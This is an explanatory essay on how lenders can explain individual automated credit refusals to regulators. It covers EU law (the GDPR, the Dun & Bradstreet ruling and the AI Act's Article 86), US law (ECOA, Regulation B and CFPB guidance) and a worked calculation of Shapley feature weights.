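# What explanations of individual automated decisions can show a regulator

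## The decision, the model and the question "why"

An automated decision is one that a computer system makes about a person from data, without a human weighing the case. Lenders use such systems to approve or refuse credit applications. An explanation of an individual decision is an account of why the system produced that result for that person. Both applicants and the regulators that supervise lenders ask for these explanations. Explainable artificial intelligence is the field that develops methods for producing them and checking whether they are true.

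Lenders that fail to explain a refusal can face fines. In May 2023, Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank in the city €300,000 because it would not give a customer comprehensible reasons for the automated refusal of a credit card, according to the authority's press release *Computer sagt Nein* (BlnBDI, 2023). Hamburg's authority announced a €492,000 fine in *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (HmbBfDI, 2025) against a financial company whose system had turned down several card applicants despite their good credit standing. The company had not adequately answered their requests for reasons.

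For example, a person applies online for a credit card. The lender's system combines the answers on the form with the person's file at a credit bureau, a company that collects records of borrowing and repayment, and declines the application within seconds. The applicant complains, and a regulator writes to the lender to ask why the system refused this person. The answer the lender can give depends first on the kind of model it uses.

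### From features to a refusal

A classical model turns a fixed list of inputs, called features, into a score. Features include income and length of credit history. The simplest classical model is a scorecard. The FDIC, the US agency that insures bank deposits, describes the most basic kind in *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of its examination manual. The lender assigns points to items on the application (length of employment, time at the current address, renting or owning, income level) and adds them up.

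The lender turns a score into a decision by applying a cut-off, which it sets according to how much risk it is willing to take. The same applicant with the same score might therefore be approved at one bank and declined at another. With some scores, a higher number means higher risk instead of lower. In the worked example in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), the model estimates the probability that the applicant will default, and the lender approves applicants at 0.25 or below and declines those above it. An applicant at 0.26 and an applicant at 0.60 get the same refusal, although the first missed approval by only 0.01.

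Some classical models are harder to read than a scorecard. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, illustrate the difference with utilisation, the share of available card credit that a person is using. A conventional scorecard gives 85 percent utilisation the same points in a fifteen-year credit file with no missed payments as in a two-year file with recent missed payments. In gradient-boosted decision trees, which add together the outputs of many small decision trees, the effect of utilisation can vary with the rest of the file. This may make the score more accurate, but the lender no longer has a table of points from which to copy its reasons.

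A large language model does not need a fixed list of features. The lender gives it the application as text, together with written instructions, and the model splits all of this into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Attention heads copy information between positions in the text, and the model then assigns a probability to each possible next token. If the instructions call for "approve" or "decline", the decision is whichever word comes out, and there may be no score or cut-off unless the lender constructs them from those probabilities. The applicant's income is a few tokens whose effect depends on the text around them, including the wording of the instructions. The input also includes details that no scorecard would receive, such as a name or a spelling mistake. A language model can also write out reasons for its answer, but these reasons are also output and need to be checked separately.

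### Explaining a model's output

The lender can read an explanation directly off a scorecard. With boosted trees or a language model, it will usually run a separate method after the decision to produce a post-hoc explanation. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, contrast this with an "introspective" explanation, which comes from the same process that produced the decision. They worry that infinitely many explanations fit any single decision, just as infinitely many curves pass through a single point, and that the person who receives an explanation may be unable to tell which kind it is. For compliance work they want introspective explanations. They admit that introspection is not enough, since a printout of every number inside a neural network would count as introspective but would be useless for all but trivial problems.

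*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) cites a 2022 finding by Bordt and colleagues that post-hoc explanations do not serve their purpose in many legal contexts. It also cites several demonstrations that a malicious provider can manipulate these explanations. The paper distinguishes post-hoc methods from mechanistic interpretability, which studies a network's internal components and includes most work on attention.

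*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. A plausible explanation may not be faithful. For example, "too many recent applications for credit" sounds like a sensible reason to refuse credit, but it is false if the model did not consider recent applications.

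The definition leaves some room for interpretation, and Shanklin and colleagues show that established measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One measure, sufficiency, keeps only the information that the explanation names and checks that the output stays about the same. Another, comprehensiveness, removes that information and checks that the output changes. Suppose an application mentions the same missed payment twice and the model reacts equally to either mention. An explanation that names only one of them does well on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness. Both results are valid because the measures test different claims, so someone has to argue for the measure that suits the purpose.

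Both measures of faithfulness compare an explanation only with the model, so an entirely faithful explanation can still omit whatever else in the lender's process led to the refusal.

The regulator's question is also about one decision, and a description of the whole model does not answer it. A description of which features matter across all applicants can be accurate and still fit this applicant badly. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* gives a credit card example in which one refusal is due mainly to the age of the credit file, with the number of recent credit inquiries a much smaller factor. In another refusal, accounts past due are by far the largest factor. No single ranking of features would have explained both refusals. An explanation of one refusal is also very weak evidence about how the model treats applicants in general.

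### Four questions inside "why"

A regulator who asks why the system refused this person could want any of four things.

1. Which information counted, and in which direction? (A short credit history lowered the score, say, while a steady income raised it.)
2. What change would have altered the result?
3. Did the system use wrong or prohibited information?
4. Was the decision justified in law?

People can easily mistake an answer to question 1 for an answer to question 2. US law requires lenders to give refused applicants the principal reasons, and the official guidance offers two sample methods for picking them. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average, either of all applicants or of those who narrowly passed. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) observes that neither method compares the applicant with the decision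 boundary, the line between refusal and approval. A factor can therefore be a real reason for the low score even if changing it would not get the applicant approved.

*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) used SHAP and LIME, two methods that lenders use widely, to pick out up to four features for each person whom a credit model refused. Changes to those features often could not reverse the refusal. In one setting, the study classed the predictions for 22.2% of refused applicants as fixed, so any list of features would have misled these applicants about their prospects.

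Answering question 3 requires evidence from outside the model, because an explanation of a score takes the input values as given. The FDIC manual notes that if a bank does not report a card's credit limit to the bureau, the scoring model may use the highest balance ever drawn instead, which can inflate utilisation and lower the score. An explanation that cited high utilisation would then describe the model's calculation accurately, even though the utilisation figure was wrong.

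Prohibited information can be harder to spot than wrong information. Earnest Operations, a student loan company, agreed in July 2025 to pay $2.5 million over its lending models, as ABA Banking Journal's *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025) reported. The settlement, the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, deals partly with a feature called the Cohort Default Rate, the average loan default rate associated with an applicant's college. The Attorney General alleges that this feature made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to lose points than White applicants. Earnest denies the allegations. If the allegations are true, the feature was a proxy, a permitted input that carries information about a prohibited one. An explanation of one refusal might well have listed the college's default rate, but it would not have shown the pattern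 by race, which only appears when someone compares many applicants.

Question 4 has even less to do with the model. Defending a reason is a separate task from naming it. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the US consumer finance regulator's official commentary on refusal notices, requires a lender to disclose an actual reason such as "age of automobile" even if the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness.

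Sudjianto and Burakov separate the statistical side of the defence from the explanation of the score. They ask how much a feature adds to what the lender already knows about the risk of default. Suppose applicants who are alike in everything except card utilisation default 10 percent of the time, and learning this applicant's utilisation raises the estimate to 20 percent. The odds of default go from 0.10/0.90 to 0.20/0.80, a factor of 2.25, so the information helps predict default. But once payment history and recent inquiries are known, utilisation may add little, even where it accounts for a large part of the applicant's shortfall in the model. Measuring how much it adds requires repayment records from other borrowers, because the refused applicant's score does not contain that information.

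### What the lender must have on file

None of the four questions has a reliable answer unless someone can reconstruct the decision. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, insist that a model's output, the decision and the action that follows are separate things, and they use the term "decision–action lineage" for an auditable chain that connects them back to the source data. For a credit refusal the chain needs at least these items:

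- The exact inputs, as they stood when the system ran. Lenders usually send the bureaus new data every month, so a file that the lender pulls again for the regulator may no longer match. For a language model the input is the entire text, instructions included, and the lender also needs the settings that govern any random choice among tokens.
- The model version. An explanation calculated on this year's model is about this year's model.
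- The cut-off in force on the day.
- Any rules that could override the score, with their thresholds and the dates on which they applied. Lenders call a rule that ends an application automatically a knockout rule.
- Any human step, including who could change the result and whether anyone did.

The Earnest settlement requires similar records. The company must keep the inputs for each application, the model's prediction, a record of how it used that prediction, and the outcome. It must also keep an inventory of its models and knockout rules showing when each was active, and document the decisions that its staff make. The last requirement addresses the Massachusetts Attorney General's allegation that, until 2018, underwriters could override the model on both approval and price, and the company had no practice for recording when they did so.

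If one item is missing from the record, a correct explanation of the score can be a wrong explanation of the decision. Suppose that the applicant had scored 15 points above the cut-off, but a knockout rule then ended the application because of an old unpaid debt to the same lender. An analyst who does not know about the rule explains the score, and reports that a short credit history lowered it more than anything else. This is correct about the score, and a test of faithfulness to the model would confirm it, but it does not explain the refusal. Another ten years of credit history would not have changed the outcome, and the debt that did decide it may not be a feature of the model. The regulator would then check the wrong record for errors and ask the lender to justify the wrong thing. Only if the cut-off were on file would the analyst at least notice that a passing score had led to a refusal.

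Under CFPB commentary, a lender that refuses someone because of an automatic-denial factor must disclose that specific factor. Earnest had automatic-denial ("knockout") rules at two of the three stages of its process. Until June 2023, one of them declined anyone without at least a green card, the US permit for permanent residence, before assessing whether they could repay. For those applicants, an explanation of a score would have had nothing to do with the refusal.

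Human steps can cause the same problem. When Earnest's staff declined an application by hand, they chose the reasons from a drop-down menu. The Massachusetts Attorney General alleges that if the real reason was not on the menu, they selected a different one from it. At times the company used a separate model to generate the reasons. When that model failed to produce a specific reason, an employee had to work out why the lending model had declined the applicant, without any insight into how it had reached that result.

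## What the law requires the answer to contain

Earnest's staff chose from a menu of reasons because US law entitles a refused applicant to a statement of reasons. EU law entitles the applicant to an explanation, which is broader, and also lets a regulator see material that the applicant may never receive.

### The right to an explanation in EU data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Its preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Where the GDPR does allow such a decision, the person can usually give their point of view, contest the result and demand that a human step in. Under Article 15(1)(h), they can also ask the controller, the organisation responsible for the processing,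 for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The main ruling on what this phrase requires is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2025.

The case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a phone contract that would have cost €10 a month. It refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her insufficiently creditworthy. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, claiming trade secrecy, and lost in October 2019. It had told CK a score and said it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. The Austrian court found that this was too little for her to understand how the score was produced.

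The company then disclosed nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done enough. CK sued again. The Vienna court in the second case saw clear signs that the company's information was false. The score the company had disclosed to CK showed very good credit standing, but the actual profiling had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

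An expert appointed by the Vienna court listed what the company would have to hand over: the data about CK, the formula behind the score, her value on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. So that CK could check this information, the expert also wanted a list of the scores that the company had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers. An analyst could use this material to recalculate her score and check whether the company had really used that rule. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR requires this much disclosure.

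The Court of Justice held that the person has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using their data to reach a result such as a credit profile. It did not adopt the expert's list. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard on its own. The person must be able to understand which of their data the system used and, as the Court added in its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how it used them. A controller cannot refuse to explain a system on the grounds that it is complicated.

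Because of the word "actually", the explanation must be faithful, so a general account of how credit scores work would not be enough. The Court applied this to CK's conflicting results, saying that if the Vienna court establishes that the real profiling differed from the "equal weighting" version, the company must explain the difference.

The Court also suggested that, for profiling like CK's, the national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which states what the output would have been if a named input had been different, and it answers question 2. The suggestion probably also means that a post-hoc explanation can qualify, since a lender can find counterfactuals by rerunning the model on altered inputs. But the Court did not make counterfactuals compulsory, and it did not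 specify how many changes the controller should report or whether the person must be able to make them. An explanation such as "With ten more years of credit history, we would have approved you" might therefore satisfy the judgment and still be of little use to the applicant.

The first half of question 3, which concerns wrong data, falls under a different part of Article 15. That part entitles people to see the data, so they can find out, for example, that a missed payment in the file belongs to somebody else. They have no comparable way to check the explanation. The Vienna court had asked whether CK must be able to verify that the decision was actually based on what the company told her. The Court of Justice answered that the explanation must describe the procedure actually used, but it did not give her the expert's list of other people's scores.

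Authorities and courts are better placed to check this. If a controller believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data, it must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much of it the person may see. The Court also ruled out an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access wherever it would compromise a business secret. Article 58 of the GDPR lets supervisory authorities obtain all the information they need for their tasks, and their staff are bound by professional secrecy.

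The applicant and the regulator can therefore receive quite different answers about the same refusal. An authority has good reason to request the formula, even though it would not count as an explanation for CK. Without the formula or access to the system itself, the authority could not tell whether the plain-language account describes the procedure the company applied.

The duty in CK's case fell on the company that calculated the score, although it was the phone operator that turned her away. A card applicant may likewise have to ask both the lender and a scoring company. In March 2025 the Austrian authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for financial service providers about what the judgment means for credit scoring.

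### Article 86 of the AI Act

A loan officer who reviews a score before refusing an application may take the decision outside the GDPR's rules, because the decision no longer rests solely on automated processing. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, covers part of this gap. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 86*, a person can demand an explanation from the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, if three conditions hold:

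- The deployer took the decision on the basis of output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act. The annex includes systems that assess creditworthiness.
- The decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person.
- The person considers that these effects harm their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The explanation must cover what part the AI system played in reaching the decision, as well as the decision's "main elements". The system's role matters most where a knockout rule decided the case, because a truthful deployer would then have to disclose that the score did not cause the refusal. The Act does not define "main elements", so it is unclear whether a list of factors would be enough or whether the deployer must also explain how each one affected the decision.

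Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right, so the right to an explanation of a fully automated refusal will probably come mainly from the GDPR.

Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but much of the Act around it does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended part of the timetable in Article 113. Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. Section 2 requires technical documentation and automatic logs, and Section 3 sets out the duties of the companies that supply and use high-risk systems. The omnibus did not amend Article 86, which is in a later chapter.

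Until December 2027, a lender could therefore owe an explanation under the AI Act without yet having to keep the records that the Act will require for it. Deployers also have a grace period for their duty under Article 26(11) to tell people that a high-risk system plays a part in decisions about them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force*. People who do not know that such a system is involved are unlikely to ask for an explanation.

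It is also unclear whether Article 86 has any systems to apply to yet. It covers high-risk systems "listed in Annex III", but the rule that makes the systems on that list high-risk is Article 6(2), in Section 1, and the omnibus postponed that section too. There are two ways to read this:

- The list is enough to identify the systems, so Article 86 already covers credit scoring. This reading gives the August 2026 date some effect. The legislators could also have postponed Article 86 along with the rest, and they did not.
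- No Annex III system is legally high-risk before 2 December 2027, so the right is empty until then.

The amended Article 111 seems to support the second reading, at least for systems already in use. With some exceptions, it applies the Act to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the Chapter III date only if the design of those systems changes significantly from that date on. Under a literal reading, a scoring system that a bank installed in 2025 would stay outside Article 86 even after December 2027, until its design changed significantly.

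No one appears to have disputed the point in print so far. Lawyers' commentary on the omnibus has dealt largely with the postponed deadlines. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* ties the new dates to Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) names credit assessment among the postponed uses. Kowalski (2026), a partner at the law firm DAC Beachcroft, advised companies in August 2026 to continue preparing and to study the European Commission's draft guidance on which systems are high-risk. A regulator who wants an explanation of a credit refusal before December 2027 has a firmer legal basis in the GDPR.

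The omnibus also changed what regulators themselves can obtain. Public authorities that protect fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination, can go through the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the AI Act, to request documentation that exists under the Act. This could help with the second half of question 3, the use of prohibited information, but there may be little to request while the documentation duties are on hold.

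### Principal reasons in US law

US lenders have a narrower duty. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant a written statement of specific reasons or tell them how to obtain one. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the statement to indicate the principal reasons. A lender cannot report only that the applicant missed the qualifying score or fell short of its internal standards. The official interpretations of Regulation B, quoted in the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), add that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and that the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.

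However, under the same interpretations a lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant", so "length of credit history" is a complete reason. The lender does not have to say that the history was too short, how long it should have been, or why a short history suggests a higher risk of default.

Suppose a lender's model rejects an applicant mainly because of a two-year credit history and heavy use of existing cards. A US notice could list only "length of credit history" and "proportion of card limits in use". That would probably not satisfy the Court of Justice, because the applicant would not learn from it how the lender used the data. Adding that a five-year history would have led to approval might satisfy the court.

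The US notice thus answers most of question 1. It names the information that counted against the applicant, but it need not describe the direction, and it leaves out whatever counted in their favour. It can also help applicants spot wrong data, since someone who has never missed a payment but reads "accounts past due" knows there is something to dispute. It does not answer question 2 or 4.

This fits only partly with what Congress wanted from the notice. According to court decisions and a 1976 Senate report cited in the circular, the notice is meant to discourage lenders from discriminating, because they know they must explain their decisions, and to help applicants correct mistakes or try to improve their standing. An applicant rejected for "length of residence", for example, would find it hard to improve without knowing what length is enough.

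The Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires a lender that relies on a credit bureau to tell the applicant that it used outside information. The lender must disclose any credit score it used, with up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if the number of recent inquiries is one of them. Disclosing these factors does not satisfy ECOA, because they explain the score and ECOA requires the reasons for the decision. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reported in November that when a lender refuses a borrower after reviewing their rental history, the borrower's rights depend on how the lender obtained that history.

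### The two withdrawn circulars

The CFPB applied the duty to complex models in two circulars advising the authorities that enforce consumer finance law. In Circular 2022-03 it concluded that lenders may not use complex algorithms if that prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. A lender's failure to understand its own methods is no defence. In a footnote, the CFPB observed that post-hoc explanation methods only approximate the model, that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, and that this may be impossible with less interpretable models.

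The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) bars a lender from relying on the checklist of reasons on the agency's sample forms when the listed reasons do not accurately or specifically identify the real ones. Earnest's drop-down menu, as the Massachusetts Attorney General describes it, would have raised the same problem.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars, along with dozens of other documents, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025) on 12 May 2025. The agency said that it now wants to issue guidance only where this is necessary and reduces the burden of compliance, that it needs less guidance because it is cutting back enforcement, and that it sees no strong reason to protect anyone who relied on documents that were never binding. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" but said it would not rely on the documents while it reviewed them.

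When the CFPB withdrew its guidance, it made no specific criticism of either circular on refusal notices. It did complain that much of its past guidance conflicted with the statutes, and in a footnote it criticised one of the withdrawn opinions, on fees for account information. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, therefore goes slightly too far in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) when it says that the CFPB did not question the content of any of the withdrawn documents.

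Lenders must still give reasons after the withdrawal. The circulars were the CFPB's reading of ECOA, Regulation B and the official interpretations, which still bind lenders and contain no exception for complex models. The main conclusion of the 2022 circular follows almost directly from them, because a lender that cannot find out which factors its model scored cannot accurately describe those factors. But lenders no longer have an explicit federal warning about post-hoc methods, and they probably face less risk of enforcement by the CFPB, which announced that it would enforce only where statutes require it to. Other federal agencies and the states share much of its jurisdiction, as the CFPB pointed out.

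### The 2026 changes to Regulation B

The CFPB amended Regulation B in a final rule of 22 April 2026. National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* lists three core changes, none of which concerns the duty to give reasons:

- The CFPB removed the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral practice that disadvantaged a protected group, even without intending it.
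- It narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying.
- It restricted special purpose credit programmes, which lenders design for particular groups, when for-profit organisations run them.

The first change matters a great deal for question 3. Under the new official comment, ECOA prohibits a neutral criterion only if it functions as a proxy that the lender designed or applied intending to advantage or disadvantage people based on a protected characteristic. On the CFPB's current reading, a racial pattern like the one alleged at Earnest would not by itself establish a violation of ECOA. The regulator would also need evidence of the lender's intent, which no explanation of a score contains.

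The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, and its opponents are challenging it in at least two federal courts. Fair lending groups and two companies, one of which makes software for detecting bias in credit models, sued in the District of Columbia, according to Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule*. They argue that ECOA's words "on the basis of" cover discriminatory effects. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations filed a second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October, according to Rouzer (2026), *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

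Even if the challengers win, lenders may escape liability for what they did in the meantime. ECOA protects a lender that acts in good faith and in conformity with an official rule, even if a court later declares the rule invalid. National Law Review's *ECOA's Safe Harbor* predicts that courts will apply this protection to the amended regulation, but treats how they will interpret "good faith" and "conformity" as less certain.

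Other regulators remain concerned about proxies. According to PYMNTS, the Federal Reserve has warned that rent and employment records used in underwriting can act as proxies for unfair lending practices.

### Guidance for banks on managing models

Bank supervisors also issue guidance on the models banks use. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, replaced guidance from 2011. The new document, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026), describes sound practice in developing, validating, monitoring and documenting models. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

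SR 26-2 is not binding and gives applicants no rights. The agencies say they will not criticise a bank for failing to comply with it, but they can still act against violations of law and against unsafe practices that stem from poor model management. The guidance contains very little on explanation. It suggests that "interpretability measures" may be a more practical way to validate a model when a bank cannot easily assess the theory behind it. The agencies do not name any such measures or specify how accurate they should be.

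Two exclusions make SR 26-2 less useful to someone investigating a refusal. The guidance does not count deterministic rules as models if no statistical, economic or financial theory underlies them, so many knockout rules probably fall outside it. The agencies also excluded generative AI, which includes large language models, and agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. They described both as novel and rapidly evolving, and left banks to choose suitable controls through their own governance. SR 26-2 therefore gives no specific guidance on validating a language model that decides card applications, but a bank using one must still give every refused applicant the accurate principal reasons that Regulation B requires.

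| Rule | Recipient | Required content | Current status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The person, on request | A concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied | In force |
| GDPR, Article 58(1)(e) | The data protection authority | All information it needs for its tasks | In force |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The person, on request | The role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision | Applies since 2 August 2026, but possibly to no systems before 2 December 2027 |
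| ECOA and Regulation B | The refused applicant | Specific, accurate principal reasons, without how or why they counted | In force; none of the core 2026 changes concerns it |
| CFPB Circulars 2022-03 and 2023-03 | Authorities enforcing consumer finance law | Guidance that complex models and sample checklists do not excuse inaccurate reasons | Withdrawn on 12 May 2025 |
| SR 26-2 | Banks and their supervisors | Nothing compulsory | Non-binding; excludes generative and agentic AI |

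## Calculating feature weights for one decision

To name the principal reasons for a refusal, a lender has to work out which features lowered the applicant's score and by how much. A lender that uses a points scorecard can do this by subtraction alone.

Suppose a scorecard has four features and a pass mark of 200, and an applicant scores 150. The lender can compare the applicant's points with the average points of everyone who applied, or with those of the people who narrowly passed. (Debt-to-income is the share of a person's income that goes on debt payments. On every feature, more points mean lower risk.)

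| Feature | Applicant | Average of all applicants | Gap | Average of narrow passes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt-to-income | 35 | 60 | −25 | 65 | −30 |
| Card use | 40 | 50 | −10 | 55 | −15 |
| Length of history | 30 | 65 | −35 | 35 | −5 |
| Recent applications | 45 | 55 | −10 | 50 | −5 |
| Total | 150 | 230 | −80 | 205 | −55 |

Each gap is a feature weight, the amount by which one feature moved the score in this decision. A feature weight has meaning only relative to a reference, the case or group the analyst compares the applicant with. This applicant lost the most points on length of history (35) when compared with all applicants. When the reference was applicants who narrowly passed, they lost the most on debt-to-income (30) and only 5 on history.

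Both sets of weights are correct. People who narrowly pass also tend to have short histories, but they make up for it with lower debts and lighter card use than the average applicant. A short history therefore distinguishes this person from applicants in general, but barely from those who narrowly passed.

Each set of weights adds up to the applicant's distance from the reference, which is 80 points in one case and 55 in the other, rather than to the 50 points by which the applicant missed the pass mark.

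### The two comparisons in Regulation B

The two comparisons are the sample methods in the CFPB's official interpretations of Regulation B. In both, a lender reports the factors on which the applicant's score "fell furthest below the average score". The narrow passes are applicants whose total score was "at or slightly above the minimum passing score". The CFPB also accepts any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either method.

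A lender that reports two reasons could therefore tell this applicant "length of history" and "debt-to-income", or "debt-to-income" and "card use". If it reported only one, the two possible notices would give different reasons. The ban on leaving out a principal reason does not settle which notice is right, because the principal reasons depend on the comparison. The CFPB sets no number of reasons, but it considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant. A lender with four features could avoid the problem by listing them all, but the applicant would learn very little.

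The CFPB leaves two further choices to the lender. It does not define "slightly above", so the lender has to decide whether a narrow pass means a score up to, say, 205 or 220. The lender may calculate the averages either while developing the scorecard or while using it. If the people who apply have changed in the meantime, the two sets of averages will give different weights for the same points and scorecard.

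Before calculating feature weights, the analyst should check which stage refused the applicant, because some lenders combine a score with an underwriter's review. If the applicant passed on the score but the underwriter refused, the reasons must come from the underwriter's review, even if the underwriter looked at the same factors as the scorecard. If the score fell between approval and refusal and the underwriter decided, the reasons must come from both stages.

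The wording on selecting reasons is the same as in 2011, when the CFPB (2011) took over the regulation from the Federal Reserve Board. Both methods require a separate score for each factor. Gradient-boosted trees have no table of points, so the lender needs another way to produce these scores.

### The Shapley formula

The most common way to calculate feature weights comes from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a group's winnings among its members when what each member adds depends on who has already joined. Analysts apply his solution to models by treating the features as the members and the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score as the winnings.

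The calculation starts from the reference and switches the features to the applicant's values one at a time, noting how much the score changes at each step. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all the orders in which the analyst could switch the features. As a formula:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

- φᵢ is the Shapley value of feature i, which serves as its feature weight.
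- n is the number of features.
- S is any set of features that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in it. The sign Σ means that the analyst adds up the results for every such set, including the empty one.
- v(S) is the score when the features in S have the applicant's values and all others have reference values.
- v(S ∪ {i}) is the score when feature i has the applicant's value as well, so the second bracket is the change that feature i makes.
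- The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The exclamation mark stands for a factorial, for example 4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24.

With all applicants as the reference, the score on the scorecard starts at 230. If the analyst switches length of history first, the score falls to 195. If the analyst switches debt-to-income first and history second, the score falls to 205 and then to 170. If the analyst switches history last, the score falls from 185 to 150. Switching history changes the score by −35 every time because the scorecard adds each feature's points independently of the others.

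The shares in the first bracket always add up to 1. With four features, the empty set has a share of 1/4, each of the six sets of one or two features has 1/12, and the set of three has 1/4. An average of changes that are all −35 is −35. The same goes for the other three features, so on an additive scorecard the formula reduces to

φᵢ = applicant's points on feature i − reference points on feature i.

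These are exactly the gaps in the table. A lender that calculates Shapley values for a scorecard, with either of the CFPB's groups as the reference, is in effect using one of the official methods.

### Why interactions need averaging

The formula is worth using only when features interact, that is, when the effect of one depends on the value of another. Suppose the lender replaces its scorecard with boosted trees that penalise high card use much more heavily when the credit history is short. For simplicity, suppose also that the applicant differs from the reference only on these two features.

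| Features with the applicant's values | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 230 |
| Card use only | 220 |
| Length of history only | 210 |
| Both | 150 |

How far card use lowers the score depends on the order in which the analyst switches the features. If the analyst switches card use first, the score falls by 10 points, from 230 to 220. If the analyst has already switched history, switching card use lowers the score by 60 points, from 210 to 150. Nothing in the model makes one order more correct than the other.

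The Shapley value averages the two. The weight for card use is (−10 − 60) / 2 = −35. Length of history gets −20 if it comes first and −70 if it comes second, so its weight is −45. The two weights account for the full 80 points.

Shapley proved that his average is the only division that meets four conditions:

- The weights add up to the total difference.
- Two features that always have the same effect get the same weight.
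- A feature that never changes the score gets zero.
- If a model is the sum of two smaller models, a feature's weight is the sum of its weights in those two.

The last condition is handy for boosted trees, since it lets software treat each tree separately and add up the results.

The conditions are reasonable, but they do not require reporting only one number per feature. In the example, card use alone takes off 10 points, history alone takes off 20, and the combination takes off another 50, which the formula splits equally between the two features. A regulator might well learn more from these three figures than from −35 and −45, because the three figures show that the model reacts mainly to high card use combined with a short history. The drawback is length, since twelve features have 66 possible pairs and there may also be interactions among three or more features.

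It is also not quite clear how Shapley values for such a model fit Regulation B. They are a natural extension of the two official comparisons, and I see no obvious alternative in the wording of the rule. But "substantially similar" means similar to the results of the official methods, and those methods give no result for a model without a score for each factor.

### Choices inside the calculation

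The formula does not specify how to fill in the reference values, so the analyst has to choose a method before calculating anything. One method is to run the model on an invented applicant who has the reference group's average values. Another is to run the model on each member of the group and average the scores. The two methods give the same result on a scorecard but can differ on other models. Suppose a model deducts 50 points from anyone who uses more than 80 percent of their card limits, and half the group uses none of its limits while the other half uses all of them. The average applicant uses 50 percent and loses no points, but the average loss across the group is 25 points.

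The analyst must also decide how to handle correlated features. Switching them independently can produce applicants who could hardly exist, such as a 22-year-old with a twenty-year credit history. To avoid this, some analysts fill in the remaining features only from people who resemble the applicant on the features already switched. This method gives conditional Shapley values, while independent switching gives interventional Shapley values.

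Conditional values can assign weight to a feature that the model ignores. Suppose a model gives 100 points for low card use and 0 for high card use, and does not use the number of cards. In the reference group, half the people have many cards and high use, and the other half have few cards and low use. An applicant with many cards and high use scores 0, which is 50 points below the group's average. Interventional values put all 50 points on card use. Conditional values put 25 on card use and 25 on the number of cards, because knowing that someone has many cards is enough to predict a score of 0. Giving the number of cards as a reason in a US refusal notice would be a mistake, since the reasons may relate only to factors that the system actually scored. Even for the plain scorecard, only interventional values give the exact gaps, unless its features are unrelated.

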